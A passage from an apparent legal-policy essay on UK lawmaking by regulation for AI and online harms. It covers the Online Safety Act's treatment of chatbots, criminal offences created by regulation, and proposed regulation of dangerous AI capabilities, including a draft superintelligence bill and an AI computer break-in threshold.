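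But the power is limited to two purposes, which exclude content that is harmful but legal, and the government argues that the resemblance to existing duties makes its use predictable. A wide power also differs from a vague offence. The owner of the recipe website cannot tell from section 216A whether ministers will regulate her, but she cannot break a duty before it exists. Whether she has fair warning depends on how clear the regulations are and how long she has to prepare. Kidron's objection is therefore mostly about who makes the law, though it also matters to certainty in one way. The Online Safety Act makes it a crime to disobey some of Ofcom's decisions, so ministers who decide which companies the Act covers may also be deciding who can commit those crimes.

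A harder problem is that old definitions were written for people. Encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person intends to encourage it, and a chatbot has no intent. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) treats chatbot output that encourages suicide as dangerous but legal, and so outside the power. The government has since listed it as illegal content. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister in March to commit to regulations that would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. Unless the regulations settle whether intent is required, companies will not know whether chatbot output that encourages suicide is illegal.

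Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said the progress report due by 31 December 2026 would strengthen Parliament's ability to check on delivery, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Home Office during the 2024 Parliament*. Ministers will at least have to explain any delay. On 8 December they opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the regulations will follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

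So the fast route will have taken at least eight months after the Act passed to produce a draft, while section 66I went from first draft to working law in about four. The comparison favours section 66I, because ministers could attach it to a Bill that was already close to passing and because a system of regulation is more complicated than a single offence. Even so, a power to make regulations saves time only if ministers know what they want to put in them.

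### Crimes made by regulation

Ministers already create crimes by regulations, usually in technical fields. Hansard's *Draft Unmanned Aircraft (Offences and Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2025* (2025) records a committee of MPs considering offences for drone operators on 18 November 2025, four weeks after ministers laid the draft before Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers require people convicted of child cruelty to keep the police informed of their names and addresses, and create offences, punishable by up to five years in prison, for those who do not. The government defended these powers by saying that the Act itself would settle who was covered and what the scheme was for.

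Parliamentary committees have objected for years to ministers creating crimes by regulations. The House of Lords Constitution Committee said in 2018 that ministers should do so only in exceptional circumstances. The Lords' Delegated Powers Committee, which examines Bills for such powers, expects the Act at least to state the maximum penalty. The committees' main concern is that Parliament cannot correct a badly drafted offence if it can only accept or reject the regulations as a whole.

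Such objections changed the Bill that became the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. The Bill let ministers create offences carrying up to ten years in prison. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, persuaded the Lords to remove that power. The Commons restored it, but the Act requires ministers to explain to Parliament why each new offence and its penalty are justified.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers used regulations to make it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse. The first English rules took effect at 1 p.m. on 26 March 2020, the moment the minister made them, and MPs did not vote on them until May. The rules changed many times afterwards. In January 2021, police in Derbyshire fined two women £200 each for driving five miles to walk beside a reservoir. The regulations allowed people to go out for exercise, and only government guidance advised them to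 stay local. The police withdrew the fines and apologised.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go much further than any of these. Under ControlAI's May draft, ministers could add to the list of precursor accelerants any technological or scientific objective that could reasonably be expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Anyone who then intentionally worked on it could go to prison for life. If a minister added long-term memory for AI agents, for example, a programmer who had been working on it lawfully could be committing the offence the next day, because the draft does not require any delay before the regulations take effect.

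The drafters probably meant both Houses to approve each addition. But clause 6(5) requires approval for regulations made "under subsection (5)", while the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). Read literally, the clause would leave additions to the default procedure in clause 39, under which regulations become law unless either House objects. The Commons last blocked regulations this way in 1979.

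The draft places much stricter duties on ministers for precautions in training, where a breach leads only to a fine. Before prescribing those precautions, ministers must publish an assessment of the dangers they have in mind, how each precaution would reduce them and why the rules go no further than necessary. They must review that assessment at least every six months. The same duties should apply to the accelerants, where the penalty is far greater.

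### What precise wording cannot do

The case for certainty has three weaknesses when technology changes quickly. The most obvious is that a clear statute can leave out a new harm, as *Gold and Schifreen* and the standalone chatbots illustrate. The clearer the statute is, the less room a judge has to extend it to that harm.

Amending the text each time creates a different problem, because people lose track of the current version. David Chambers pleaded guilty to evading duty on tobacco, and a judge ordered him to pay £66,120. In 2008, the Court of Appeal was about to give its judgment when a prosecution lawyer noticed that different regulations had applied to tobacco for the previous seven years. Until then, neither the judges nor the lawyers on either side had known. Lord Justice Toulson complained that much statute law was no longer accessible in practice, even to the courts.

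The law on intimate images is moving in the same direction. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 gained sections 66A to 66I in less than two and a half years. A large company can pay somebody to keep up with these changes, but a volunteer who publishes image models probably cannot.

If a drafter uses open wording to avoid constant amendment, the detail has to come from somewhere else, usually a regulator's guidance. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government first proposed the online safety law, defended this approach to peers on 3 November 2026. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), he said that a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written.

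The other witnesses gave reasons for caution. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work had helped to persuade Wright, still supported broad principles but had noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrated on what Parliament had specifically mentioned, such as taking down content and checking ages. Three years after the Act passed, Damian Collins, who had chaired the committee that examined the draft Bill, disagreed with Ofcom about one of the Act's central duties. He thought the Act clearly required platforms to search actively for illegal content, but said that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, had denied in its evidence that any such duty existed.

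The Online Safety Act also shows that broadly worded duties do not keep a statute up to date if its scope is fixed. Its general duty to protect users from illegal content would have suited chatbots quite well, but some chatbots were not a kind of service it covered.

Regulations can also refer to an outside document "as amended from time to time", so that the law changes whenever the document does. In 2026 the government took such a power so that it could use a research organisation's findings to identify the online services most popular with children. This is a sensible way to keep a list of popular apps current, but if a crime depended on a laboratory's latest safety test in the same way, somebody could become guilty because a web page had changed.

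### The price of fair warning

A defender of certainty can accept all this and still argue that fair warning requires tolerating some gaps. Schifreen and Gold went free although most people probably thought they had done something wrong. But everyone else learned that prosecutors could not use forgery law against hacking, and Parliament then created a specific hacking offence. A legislature that closes every gap in advance has to use words that also cover people nobody wants to punish.

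Section 66I supports the second half of this argument, that Parliament can act quickly when it wants to. It also shows the drawback of haste, because its reasonable-person test leaves the makers of general-purpose models unsure whether the offence covers them.

The argument for waiting until a case exposes a gap in the law is weaker when the first case might be a catastrophe. Society could survive a few years without a hacking offence, but an epidemic that an AI system helped to start could do irreversible harm before the legislature acted. A power to issue emergency orders suits that danger better than a vaguely defined offence.

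For ordinary offences, the Act can define the kind of wrong and let ministers adjust how it is measured. For the break-in test suggested earlier, with its limit of 20 computers out of 100, Parliament should decide what the developer must do and know to be guilty, and set the maximum sentence. Ministers could change the figure of 20, or replace the computers with ones that are harder to break into, if the Act required them to publish their evidence, get the approval of both Houses and give developers three months' notice. Each change could expire after two years unless Parliament put it into the Act, so that the text people read stayed close to the current law.

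If ministers lowered the figure to 15 on 1 March, a company whose model had broken into 18 computers would have until 1 June to apply for permission or stop training. Nothing the company had done before 1 June could become a crime.
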